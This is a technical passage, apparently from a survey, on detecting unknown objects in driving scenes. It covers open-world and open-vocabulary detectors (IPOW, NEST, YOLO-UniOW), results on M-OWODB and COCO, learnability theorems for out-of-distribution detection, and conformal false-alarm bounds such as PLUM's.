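IPOW finds unknown objects by looking for attributes that several known classes share. Lv and colleagues asked a large language model to list these attributes, such as four legs for cats and dogs or wheels for buses and cars. They turned the phrases into vectors with CLIP's text encoder and trained the detector to measure how strongly each box matches them. IPOW treats a box as a candidate unknown object if it matches a shared attribute well, or if a model of typical background cannot reproduce its features.

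Lv and colleagues added the detector's parts one at a time on the first M-OWODB task. Making the proposal network less biased towards known classes raised recall from 21.8% to 25.9%. Because the detector found more objects, it also gave more unknown objects a known label (8,029, up from 6,765). The shared attributes had the largest effect, raising recall from 23.3% to 45.4%, and the background model raised it further to 50.4%.

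The last part reduces misnaming by multiplying the probability of a known class by the geometric mean of the object's match scores for that class's shared attributes. Suppose a detector gives a camel a probability of 0.8 for "horse", whose attributes are four legs, a tail and a mane. If the camel's match scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their geometric mean is about 0.42, and the score for "horse" drops to 0.33. This example uses a strength of 1 for the correction, which is adjustable. In the experiment, the correction lowered the number of misnamed unknown objects from 6,264 to 3,648 and left recall almost unchanged, at 50.1%.

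The approach depends on the known classes having something in common with the unknown ones. Lv and colleagues say this is why S-OWODB is harder for IPOW. On DIOR, a set of aerial and satellite images, IPOW raised recall of unknown objects from 2.8% to 19.9%, but still missed about four in five.

### Where detectors lose unknown objects

Zhang and colleagues traced all 15,704 unknown objects of the first M-OWODB task through their own detector to see where it lost each one. The detector starts from random boxes and refines them in six stages.

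A version of the detector with outputs for only the 20 known classes produced at least one refined box that fitted the object for 67.3% of the unknown objects, and none for the rest. It gave all the objects with a fitting box a known label because it had no others. It labeled trucks "car" 66% of the time.

The second version had an extra output, "not known", for everything outside the label list, including background. This almost eliminated misnaming, but the detector then found only 0.5% of the unknown objects. The detector keeps only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and boxes on background had higher "not known" scores (median 0.84) than boxes on unknown objects (median 0.69). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because unknown objects often look like a known class, whereas background does not. Boxes on background therefore filled most of the 100 places. The detector had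 located and labelled 61.1% of the unknown objects correctly but discarded their boxes at this step.

Reversing the order, so that boxes with a low "not known" score ranked first, raised recall to 37.6%. NEST uses a ranker that predicts each box's overlap with an object, which raised recall to 43.5% and cut the share of unknown objects lost in the final selection to 18.7%. Like OLN, the ranker trains only on boxes that overlap a labelled object by more than a set amount, so it isn't penalised for scoring unlabelled objects highly.

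So choosing which boxes to keep was a bigger problem for this detector than locating the objects. Part of NEST's improvement comes from using more of the 100 places for unknown objects than other detectors do. When Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to the same number of "unknown" boxes as each competing detector, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as that detector did.

### Naming the broader category

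A box labelled "unknown" doesn't show whether the object is likely to move, so NEST also assigns each unknown object to a broader category, such as "animal" or "furniture". It represents each known class as a Gaussian in feature space and builds a category from the Gaussians of its members, which it widens to leave room for classes it has not seen. To learn how much room to leave, it hides a known class during training. If it hides giraffes, for example, it has to place a giraffe in "animal" based only on dogs.

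Zhang and colleagues tested this on a third benchmark, which randomly divides the COCO classes among four tasks. In its third task, every unknown class belongs to a category with known members, and NEST chose the right category for 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found. It found and correctly categorised 26.7% of all unknown objects. A driving system could use the category "animal" for a camel, but it would have to allow for the category being wrong about half the time.

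### Boxes from a one-stage detector's features

Martinez-Seras and colleagues tried to find ignored objects without retraining the detector, a YOLOv8 model trained on PASCAL VOC. They hypothesized that the model's feature maps respond to unknown objects even when it outputs no box for them.

The method takes the feature map with the highest resolution and measures how much the values vary at each position, which gives a single greyscale image. It then applies several brightness thresholds and draws a box around each connected bright region. This produces far too many boxes, so the method keeps only the few that rank best by their distances to the known classes. Boxes rank higher if they are much closer to some classes than to others, on the assumption that background is about equally far from all of them. A camel should pass this test because it resembles a horse much more than a sofa, but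 an object that resembles no known class may not.

The tests used two sets of COCO images in which other researchers had labelled extra unknown objects. COCO-OoD has 504 images with only unknown objects, and COCO-Mix has 897 images with both known and unknown objects. The table gives the results on COCO-OoD and the accuracy on the known classes of PASCAL VOC.

| Method | Unknown recall | Unknown precision | Known-class mAP |
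|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, feature distance | 12.7% | 57.8% | 66.2 |
| The same, with boxes from the feature map | 27.0% | 23.9% | 66.2 |
| The same as the first row, with a lower confidence threshold | 23.8% | 38.1% | 62.9 |
| YOLOv8, MSP | 29.8% | 56.5% | 71.9 |
| UnSniffer | 53.5% | 43.3% | 46.4 |
| ORE | 78.2% | 15.3% | 24.3 |

The extra boxes more than doubled recall, but more than three quarters of the boxes labelled "unknown" were then wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 gave nearly the same recall with better precision, but reduced accuracy on known classes by about three points. MSP did better still without any extra boxes. The feature distance had evidently been classing many unknown objects as known after the detector had boxed them.

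The results on COCO-Mix show that a better score and extra boxes help with different objects. The feature distance flagged 7.5% of the 2,658 unknown objects and left a known label on another 368 (14%). MSP flagged 15.3% and left a known label on about 5%. In both cases, YOLOv8 had boxed only about a fifth of the unknown objects. Adding boxes from the feature map raised the recall of the feature distance from 7.5% to 15.0%, but 368 objects still had a known label, so the gain came from objects that the detector had not boxed.

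The last two rows of the table show detectors trained to find unknown objects. Recall can be misleading by itself. ORE found 78% of the unknown objects, but 85% of its "unknown" boxes were wrong, and its accuracy on known classes was half that of an ordinary Faster R-CNN (48.3). Its recall on M-OWODB was only 4.9%, so recall figures from different benchmarks are not comparable.

### How open-vocabulary detectors work

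An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names from the user at run time, so the user can add "camel" without retraining it. Such detectors rely on a model like CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures to give similar vectors to a picture and a matching description.

The detector computes a vector for each candidate region and gives the region the name from the user's list whose vector is most similar, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that most methods put each name into several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", before computing its vector.

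Suppose the region around a camel has these similarities:

| Name | Similarity |
|---|---|
| camel | 0.31 |
| pedestrian | 0.21 |
| car | 0.15 |

With "camel", "pedestrian" and "car" on the list, the detector labels the region "camel". Without "camel", the best match is "pedestrian". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, and with the same scaling, a detector choosing between only "pedestrian" and "car" would give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.998. The softmax only compares the names on the list with one another, so it can't indicate whether a better name is missing.

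### Someone has to supply the name

An open-vocabulary detector works well for a user who wants to find camels, but is much less helpful to one who did not expect any. *YOLO-UniOW* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) criticizes YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, for this limitation. The user must list every class YOLO-World should detect, but nobody can predict every class that will turn up, and some objects are hard to describe in words.

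They add a wildcard to the list of class names. They found that the plain word "object" already picks out many things that have no name on the list, and they improve its vector by training it briefly on the labelled boxes of the pretraining data, with every box labelled "object". Since "object" also matches known classes such as pedestrians and cars, they train a second vector, "unknown", on boxes that "object" detects with high confidence and that overlap little with labelled known objects.

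With the wildcard, the detector can find a camel without being given the word "camel". But like ORE, it then relies on class-agnostic objectness and pseudo-labels. It has an advantage over ORE because it learned what objects look like from a much wider range of classes.

### What has the model already seen?

That wider range makes it hard to say which classes are unseen. Lv and colleagues argue that models trained on huge collections of images and text have in effect already been trained on the benchmarks' "unknown" classes, just without the labels. They call this implicit data leakage.

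The problem also affects some open-world detectors. Zhang and colleagues list several that learn from other pretrained models. One of them, SKDF, gets its training boxes from an open-vocabulary model that received the class names of LVIS, a large dataset. Those classes include zebras and laptops, which are both "unknown" in the first M-OWODB task. Another, MEPU, uses a model trained without labels on all the COCO training images.

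IPOW is a borderline case. It never receives the names of the unknown classes, but it depends on a language model and on CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP was trained on captioned pictures of a very wide range of subjects. Its lead over NEST may partly reflect this outside knowledge. But NEST, like most open-world detectors, starts from a backbone trained on ImageNet. The standard ImageNet-1k list includes classes for zebras and Arabian camels, so such a backbone may have been trained on hundreds of labelled camel pictures before the detector was trained on street scenes.

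A developer can check a detector's label list in minutes, but checking a web-scale training collection is much harder. Searching the captions for "camel" would miss every picture of a camel whose caption doesn't mention it. Having seen camels in training is an advantage if the only goal is to detect them. It becomes a problem when someone uses a benchmark result as evidence about objects that nobody thought of, because those are the least likely to be in the collection.

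Miller and colleagues accept that web-scale data contain most conceivable classes, so they count an object as unknown to an open-vocabulary detector if its class is missing from the user's list of names. A developer can always check whether a class is on that list, and the definition also fits the way these detectors fail.

### Matching an unlisted object to a listed name

To measure these failures, Miller and colleagues ran seven open-vocabulary detectors twice on COCO's validation images. In the first run, they used all 80 class names and recorded the correct detections. In the second, they removed the names of all classes labelled in the image. For a picture of a person on a horse, they removed "person" and "horse", leaving 78 names. Every box in the second run was an error, provided the image's labels were complete.

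The detectors made between 100,000 and 1,500,000 such errors on fewer than 5,000 images. These counts include boxes with very low confidence, which a user would normally discard, but confidence separated the errors from the correct detections poorly. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the boxes above the threshold were correct, depending on the detector.

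Most of these detectors already had a "none of these" entry, usually a vector of zeros, for background and unlisted objects, but this did not solve the problem. Pretraining on a class did not solve it either. Horses are surely common in web pictures, but a detector with no "horse" on its list can't use that name, and another name may match the horse well enough to be used instead.

The percentages would be different on a real street. The test includes a run for every image in which all the labelled objects are missing from the list, so unlisted objects are far more common than they would be for a car. Some of the errors are also boxes that contain no object. The image-classifier test avoids this second problem because each image gets exactly one label per run. CLIP labelled 31,023 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures correctly in the first run and mislabelled all 50,000 in the second, because the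 correct labels were missing from the list. Accepting every answer would give a precision of 38%. A threshold on the softmax score that kept 95% of the correct answers raised this only to 46%.

Adding names to a detector's list leaves fewer objects unlisted, but Miller and colleagues found that it also made the models worse at rejecting unlisted objects and led them to confuse more of the listed classes with one another. For example, a street detector with a thousand extra names on its list has more ways to mislabel a pedestrian.

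### Asking a second model about a detection

Large pretrained models can also check the output of an ordinary detector. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* does this with an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. If a detector labels a camel "pedestrian", the method removes the contents of the box, has the generator fill the gap with a pedestrian, and compares the result with the original picture. A generated pedestrian should differ much more from a camel than from a real pedestrian, so the method treats a large difference as a sign that the object is unknown. The paper reports that this consistently outperforms existing methods.

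The idea is that the two models should make different mistakes because they learned different tasks. A detector trained only to tell pedestrians from cars may have ignored the camel's hump, but a generator has to produce a whole pedestrian, including details that a classifier can neglect. The method needs only the names of the known classes, so nobody has to list possible unknown objects, such as camels, in advance.

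The check's weak point is the comparison, because real pedestrians differ in clothing, posture and size. If the comparison is too strict, it will raise false alarms on unusual pedestrians, and if it is too loose, it will accept a camel as a pedestrian. Running an image generator for each detection also takes far more computation than a score such as energy, which matters in a moving car. Like a novelty score, the check works only on objects the detector has already drawn a box around.

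## Can any method be guaranteed to recognise every unseen class as new?

No, not if the method learns only from known objects and unseen classes can look like anything. A small example shows the difficulty.

Suppose every possible object falls into one of 100 cells, each standing for one kind of appearance. Known objects fall into 50 of these cells, all equally often, but the developer does not know which 50. She collects 50 training examples, some of which land in the same cell. The chance that a particular one of those 50 cells gets no example is (49/50)⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so on average about 18 of them stay empty. The 50 cells that known objects never enter are also empty.

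A rule that accepts only the visited cells raises a false alarm on 36% of new objects from known classes. A rule that also accepts the empty cells avoids these false alarms, but if camels fall into one of the empty cells, it accepts every camel. Compromises only trade one error for the other. Accepting a random half of the empty cells halves the false alarms to 18%, but the rule then has a 50% chance of accepting an unseen class confined to one empty cell.

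She cannot determine from the training data which rule is right. If cell 73 is empty, it may be a known cell that happened to get no examples, or it may be the cell where camels fall. The 50 examples are the same in both cases, so any method that learns from them will treat cell 73 the same way in both and be wrong in one.

Collecting 200 examples would leave fewer than one known cell empty on average and reduce the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. But if the known objects were spread over 5,000 cells instead of 50, then with 50 examples, 99% of further known objects would fall in empty cells.

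### Unknown objects with familiar scores

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every novelty score fails on some unknown objects, even if the developer knows the exact distribution of the known ones, so more data would not solve the whole problem.

The proposition treats detection as a statistical test of a single input x, which comes either from the distribution P of known objects or from some other distribution Q. The test computes one number, φ(x), and flags x if that number falls in a chosen range. MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance are all examples of φ. The proposition applies to any φ that gives the same value to many different inputs. For each such φ, some distributions Q other than P produce objects that the test flags exactly as often as known ones, whatever range is chosen.

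The proof groups all inputs by their score. It constructs Q with the same share of objects in each group as P, but a different mix of objects within the groups. Scores therefore have the same distribution under P and Q, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the FPR95 is 95%.

For example, suppose known objects have two features with independent standard normal distributions. If the score φ is the logarithm of their density, it depends only on an object's distance from the origin. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath move each point onto the diagonal line where the two features are equal, keeping its distance from the origin the same. The point (3, 4), at distance 5, moves to about (3.54, 3.54). Unknown objects made this way all lie on one line, yet their scores have exactly the same distribution as those of known objects. A score based on the difference between the two features would detect them, but it would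 fail on some other class.

The same applies to a detector's energy score. Many different images produce the same energy, so an unseen class could have the same distribution of energies as pedestrians. The striped textures in Li and colleagues' tests came close to matching it.

In the two-feature example, the unknown objects lie where known objects can also occur. A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that no test can be free of errors when the supports of P and Q overlap. For example, a distant pedestrian and a distant camel seen from the front may both appear as the same few dark pixels. If a car's detector draws 100 boxes with exactly those pixels, 90 on pedestrians and 10 on camels, the best possible rule accepts them all and misclassifies the 10 camels as known objects.

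If the supports are disjoint, perfect knowledge of P is enough to separate known objects from unknown ones completely, because the true density is above zero for every known object and zero for every unknown one. But a developer has only an estimate of the density, and a small error in it can ruin the separation.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible pictures of known objects, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible pictures of unknown ones. A model wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the unknown pictures and the other 99% to the known ones, spread evenly within each group. Each unknown picture then has a probability of 0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, and each known picture has 0.99 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000099. Every unknown picture is rated more probable than every known one, so the AUROC is 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of known pictures, the usual measure of fit, is only slightly worse than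 it would be without the error (−13.8255 instead of −13.8155).

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think errors of this kind explain why image generators trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

### What a method can learn from known objects

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a method can learn to detect unknown objects from examples of known ones alone. They measure a rule h by its risk. If α is the share of unknown objects among those the detector meets, the risk is

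R(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

If there is one known class and each mistake counts as 1, R_in is the false-alarm rate and R_out is the share of unknown objects that the rule accepts. With several known classes, R_in also includes errors where the rule assigns an object to the wrong known class.

A method can choose only from a certain set of rules, such as those a particular network can compute. The task is learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk in its set as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

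Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable case must meet, which they call the linear condition. For every α,

lowest R(h) = (1 − α) × lowest R_in(h) + α × lowest R_out(h).

With one known class, the right-hand side is 0 if the available rules include one that accepts everything, and so raises no false alarms, and one that flags everything, and so misses no unknown objects. The left-hand side is 0 only if, however small the tolerance, some single rule keeps both kinds of error below it.

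The linear condition is necessary because the method is trained without unknown objects and so cannot estimate α, the proportion of objects that are unknown. Its rule must be nearly optimal whether unknown objects are very rare or very common, so it must do well on both known and unknown objects. When only one pair of distributions is possible, the condition is also sufficient.

The linear condition fails when the supports overlap. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians and a tenth of camels produce pictures that nobody could tell apart, and the rest are easy to distinguish. Accepting the ambiguous pictures gives a risk of 0.1 × α, and flagging them gives 0.1 × (1 − α). If 1% of objects are camels, accepting is better (0.001 against 0.099). If 99% are camels, flagging is better by the same margin. The lowest possible risk is above 0 in both cases, which violates the condition, and the right choice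 cannot be determined from the known objects.

So no method can learn the task for all pairs of distributions unless every rule it can choose from divides known from unknown in the same way. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, a metric that does not depend on α.

### Classes that never look alike

The task may not be learnable even when the supports are disjoint. Assuming overlap may be too pessimistic, since few pictures of camels could pass for pictures of pedestrians. Fang and colleagues' theorem on disjoint supports uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way.

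A simple rule accepts one interval on a line and flags everything outside it. Given two points, an interval can accept both, either one alone, or neither. Given three, no interval can accept the outer two and flag the middle one, so the set of all such rules has VC dimension 2. In ordinary classification, where the training data include every class, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a method can learn.

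That guarantee does not carry over to unknown objects. Fang and colleagues proved that no method limited to a set of rules with finite VC dimension can learn the task for all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, provided that some rule in the set accepts infinitely many inputs and at least one rule flags each input.

For example, suppose a rule accepts only objects inside a single interval, and half of the known objects lie at 1, the other half at 3, and camels at 2. An interval from 1 to 3 raises no false alarms but accepts every camel, so its risk is α. An interval around 1 alone accepts no camels but flags half of the known objects, so its risk is (1 − α) ÷ 2. No interval avoids both errors, and the better choice again depends on α. More flexible rules could handle this arrangement, but any class of rules with finite VC dimension will fail on some other arrangement.

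Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues studied fully connected networks, in which every unit passes its output to every unit of the next layer, and detectors that threshold the MSP or energy of these networks. They proved that a large enough network can learn the task for all pairs with disjoint supports if the number of possible inputs is finite, but that no network can if the number is infinite.

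In the cell example, with M cells and n examples, the rule that accepts only visited cells has an average false-alarm rate of at most M ÷ (2.7 × n), however the known objects are distributed among the cells. Because M is finite, a developer can make this rate as low as she likes by collecting enough examples. Digital images are also finite in number, but a colour image of just 32 × 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² different values, a number with about 7,400 digits. No developer could collect enough examples to visit that many cells, so the positive half of the theorem has little practical value for images.

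In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the limit on the rules, allowing a method to accept any set of inputs. They also distinguished uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, the developer can state in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy, whatever the distributions are. In non-uniform learning, the method can take as many examples as the particular case requires, but it must eventually stop.

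Even with both freedoms, every method has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions with disjoint supports. If one object in ten is unknown, this bound is 0.09. Accepting every object as known has a risk of 0.10, so no method can guarantee much improvement over making no attempt to detect unknown objects.

The proof is like the cell example, but with infinitely many cells. Suppose known objects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a method stops after a million examples. Now suppose we move the few known objects in a gap one billionth wide elsewhere, and put an unseen class at a single point y inside the gap. The chance that any of the million examples would have landed in the gap is at most 0.1%. The method therefore almost always receives the same data, and produces the same rule, with or without the gap.

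If the method is to keep its risk at or below λ when the unseen class is at y, it can accept y with a probability of at most about λ ÷ α. But y could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies to every point. When there is no gap, the method must then flag at least a share 1 − λ ÷ α of the known objects, which gives

λ ≥ (1 − α) × (1 − λ ÷ α),

and this simplifies to λ ≥ α(1 − α). Making the gap narrower removes the small error from the 0.1%.

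A very simple set of rules can separate the two classes in this example. Each rule accepts everything between 0 and 1 except one point, and the set has VC dimension 1. The result therefore disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work that the task would be learnable with such a simple set, as long as the set always contained a rule that did well on both known and unknown objects.

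### Separation and smoothness

The proof relies on an unseen class that fits into an arbitrarily narrow gap between known objects. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the task is learnable under assumptions that rule out such a class.

The simplest assumption is a minimum separation, where the developer knows a distance τ such that every unknown object is more than τ away from every possible known object. The method can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Under this assumption, it never accepts an unknown object, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the region of known objects.

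If known objects are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.1, each example makes it safe to accept everything within 0.1 of it. After 50 examples, the chance that a new known object is too far from all of them to be accepted is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In the cell case, where an example in one cell gave no information about the next, 50 examples left a false-alarm rate of 36%.

Separation alone gives only non-uniform learning, because known objects could form any number of widely spaced clusters. For any number of examples N, there could be 2N clusters of known objects and N clusters of unknown ones. The examples reach at most N of the known clusters, so at least half of the known clusters contain no examples and can't be told apart from the unknown ones. Garov and Chaudhuri use this argument to prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no method can guarantee a risk below the smaller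 of α and (1 − α) ÷ 2, where α is the proportion of objects that are unknown. If a tenth of the objects are unknown, the limit is 0.1, which is again no better than accepting everything.

The theorem applies when the possible pairs of distributions can split arbitrarily many points into known and unknown in every way. This condition is the counterpart of an infinite VC dimension, and it assumes that the objects can be distributed freely within their supports.

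Learning becomes uniform if the known objects also lie in a bounded region, with no two of them farther apart than a known distance R. The proof divides the region into small cubes with a diagonal of τ. Once a cube contains an example, the method accepts the whole cube. With d features, the number of cubes is at most

M = (2 × √d × R ÷ τ)ᵈ.

If R is ten times τ, two features give at most 800 cubes. For that many cubes, by the proof's bound, about 155,000 examples would be enough to keep false alarms below 5% with 95% probability. Ten features give about 10¹⁸ cubes, and the 2,048 features that PLUM uses give about 10⁶⁰⁵⁵. These are worst-case figures. Real features may vary in far fewer independent ways than their number suggests, in which case a developer would need far fewer examples.

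The second kind of assumption is smoothness. The supports are disjoint but can touch, and the density f of either the known or the unknown objects satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ

for constants C and γ that the developer knows. This property is called Hölder continuity, and it prevents the density from changing abruptly.

Suppose the density of unknown objects is smooth, with C = 4 and γ = 1. It must be 0 at every known example, so at a distance of 0.01 it can be at most 0.04. An interval that extends 0.01 to either side of an example then contains at most 0.04% of all unknown objects. Fifty such intervals, enough to cover everything from 0 to 1, contain at most 2%. Halving the width of the intervals doubles the number needed but halves this limit, so with enough examples the limit can be as close to 0 as desired.

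If the density of known objects is smooth instead, few known objects lie close to unknown ones. The method can then accept only regions that contain many examples. It will mistake some known objects in the sparse regions near the boundary for new ones, but only a few.

Garov and Chaudhuri also considered known objects that form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A method could then accept everything that lies between training examples. This works on a line but can fail in two or more dimensions, because nearly all the known objects may lie on the region's boundary. If they lie on a circle, the polygon formed by the examples touches the circle only at its corners, so new known objects almost always fall outside the polygon. Requiring the known objects to follow a distribution with a density prevents this, because the probability that an object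 lies on the boundary is then zero.

The table summarises the results.

| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Learnable without an advance limit on examples? | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| They are always more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a bounded region of known inputs |
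| They never coincide, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only with a further assumption, such as a bounded region of known inputs |
| They never coincide, and the known inputs form a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if the region is bounded |

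Other assumptions can also make the task learnable. Fang and colleagues prove one such result for the case where known and unknown objects together cover the whole range of inputs, with neither too few nor too many in any part. Any area without known objects must then contain unknown ones, which the developer in the cell example could not assume. The result also requires a set of rules with limited flexibility that contains a perfect rule for every pair of distributions.

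Some theory assumes a specific distribution for the known classes. Morteza and Li (2021) show in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* that if the classes are equally common and Gaussian with a shared covariance, a score combining the Mahalanobis distances to all the class means ranks inputs in the same order as their true density.

### How far the theorems apply to detectors

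The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. Every method fails on some unseen class, but that class need not be one that a detector would meet on a road, such as camels. Camels vary in size, colour and posture, unlike a class that occupies a single point in a gap one billionth wide. A high AUROC in a benchmark therefore does not contradict the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that nobody chooses a benchmark's unknown objects to defeat a particular method, and they expect more positive results from a theory of average cases. They also concede that their positive results do not yet explain why novelty scores work as well as they do in practice.

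The theorems also apply only to inputs judged one at a time. In Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's two-feature example, no threshold on the density can flag a single point on the diagonal more reliably than chance, but twenty consecutive points on that line would form an obvious pattern when viewed together. A driving system that collects unusual detections over many hours could use such patterns, though they would not help it recognise the first object it meets from a new class.

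Real classes may satisfy the separation condition in the images but fail it in the detector's features, as dogs and cats did in one of Li and colleagues' networks. Where the features of two classes overlap, every score computed from them makes errors, however much training data the developer has. A developer can satisfy the boundedness condition by scaling every feature vector to length 1, as PLUM and SIREN do, but this doesn't ensure that the features of camels are far from those of pedestrians.

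Developers also can't check the separation for a class that nobody has seen. They can measure how far pedestrians are from one another and, if they have pictures of deer, how far deer are from pedestrians, but neither measurement shows how far camels are from pedestrians. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make the same point about the weaker assumption of disjoint supports, which they consider reasonable for their image datasets but untestable.

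A cautious developer might assume a very small τ, but this quickly becomes expensive. With ten features, halving τ multiplies the number of cubes in the proof by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known objects, may well be larger than the distance to the nearest unseen class, and the guarantee against missed novelties then no longer holds. (The next section covers guarantees that use extra data or promise less.)

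The positive theorems also assume that new objects from known classes come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the developer collected all her pictures in clear weather, pedestrians in fog may not come from that distribution, in which case the bound on false alarms does not apply to them.

Finally, the theorems assume that every object reaches the rule that decides whether it is new, so they do not cover ignored objects, which made up most of the unknown objects in Montoya and colleagues' tests on COCO images.

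## Which guarantees can be proved, and under what assumptions?

The impossibility theorems apply to methods that learn only from known objects and have to cope with any unseen class. A developer can still prove something by bounding a different error, or by collecting data that contain unknown objects. Most of the proved bounds limit false alarms. A few limit missed novelties, errors caused by new classes, or a network's confidence on certain inputs. They all apply to whole images or to objects that the detector has already boxed, so none of them limits how many objects it ignores. (The next two sections cover theorems about slots and bounds based on attributes.)

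### False alarms

A developer can bound the false-alarm rate of any novelty score by ranking each new detection against known objects, as PLUM does. The n reference detections must have played no part in building the score. If a high score means that an object looks familiar, the rank of a new detection with score s is its conformal p-value:

u = (1 + number of reference scores at or below s) ÷ (n + 1).

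The system flags the new object if u is at most a chosen level α, such as 0.05.

Suppose the new object is a pedestrian and there are 99 references, which makes 100 scores in all. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the pedestrian's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Her u is at most 0.05 only if her score is among the five lowest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 ÷ 100. Ties can only make it smaller. In general, the chance is at most

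l ÷ (n + 1), where l is α × (n + 1) rounded down,

and this is never more than α. The argument makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how the network computes them. It does need enough references. With only 18, the smallest possible u is 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.053, so a test at the 5% level never flags anything.

The bound holds even for a useless score. If the score is a random number unrelated to the image, a pedestrian's score is still equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the false-alarm rate is still 5%. But the same is true of a camel's score, so the test flags only 5% of camels. The bound would also hold for a score that always ranked camels as more familiar than pedestrians, and the test would then flag no camels.

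Lee and colleagues relate u to the usual benchmark metrics. If the values of u for known detections are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

- AUROC = 1 − the average u of unknown detections
- FPR95 = the share of unknown detections with u above 0.05

A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 95% at a 95% true positive rate. Both metrics depend on which unknown objects the test contains, so a proof about known objects alone cannot guarantee their values.

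The bound also holds only on average over the reference sets a developer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the scores are independent and continuous, the actual false-alarm rate for a given reference set follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. With 99 references and a 5% level, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, and about one reference set in 40 gives a rate above 10%. With 999 references, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

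Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that, for at least 90% of reference sets, the bound holds at every level at once. With 1,000 references, one version of this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The correction makes the limit on false alarms more reliable, but the test flags fewer camels.

Neither version holds if the known objects themselves change. Suppose the reference scores follow a standard normal distribution and fog lowers pedestrians' scores by one standard deviation. A threshold that flags the lowest 5% of reference scores then flags about 26% of pedestrians in fog.

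### False alarms by box size

When all boxes share a single reference set, PLUM's distance gives uneven false alarm rates across groups of boxes, as MSP and energy do. Lee and colleagues found that, at the 5% level on BDD100K, it flagged none of the known objects in one group and 36.6% in another. PLUM therefore ranks each box only against the references in its own group, using eight groups in total. The proof above then applies within each group, as long as the new box is exchangeable with that group's references.

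Separate rankings can also make it easier to tell unknown objects from known ones. In Lee and colleagues' artificial example with small and large boxes, unknown objects average 2 units farther out than known objects of the same size, and every distance has a standard deviation of 1.

The difference between two independent distances then has a standard deviation of √2. For two boxes of the same size, the chance that the unknown object is farther out is therefore Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 0.921, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A single ranking also compares small boxes with large ones, which gives four equally common pairings (with average distances in brackets):

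| Known object | Unknown object | Average difference in distance | Chance that the unknown one is farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| small box (10) | small box (12) | 2 | 0.921 |
| large box (0) | large box (2) | 2 | 0.921 |
| small box (10) | large box (2) | −8 | 0.000 |
| large box (0) | small box (12) | 12 | 1.000 |

The average of the last column is 0.711, so a single ranking has an AUROC of 71%. Ranking each size separately compares only boxes of equal size, which raises the AUROC to 92% and lowers the FPR95 from 61.8% to 36.1%. The effect was similar for real boxes on PASCAL VOC, where ranking boxes within their size level raised the AUROC of PLUM's distance from 0.742 to 0.918.

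PLUM's references do not quite satisfy the assumption of the proof, because they come from images on which the detector trained. The detector may give those objects more familiar scores than it gives to new ones. Lee and colleagues prove a second bound that allows for this:

false-alarm rate in a group ≤ α + δ.

δ is the largest amount, over the relevant range of low scores, by which the share of new objects from known classes scoring below a given value exceeds the share of references scoring below it. A developer can estimate δ from labelled images that the detector has not trained on. For PLUM with Faster R-CNN, the largest estimate in any group was 3.0 percentage points on PASCAL VOC and 5.2 on BDD100K. With one reference set for all boxes, the largest estimates were 27.0 and 49.1 points.

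At the 5% level, PLUM's measured false-alarm rates ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% across the groups on PASCAL VOC and from 2.6% to 5.8% on BDD100K. The 7.5% comes from a group with 362 references. Lee and colleagues calculate that a rate between 2.4% and 8.1% would be expected for that group even if the assumption held exactly. No group exceeded its expected range for either detector at any of the three levels they tested.

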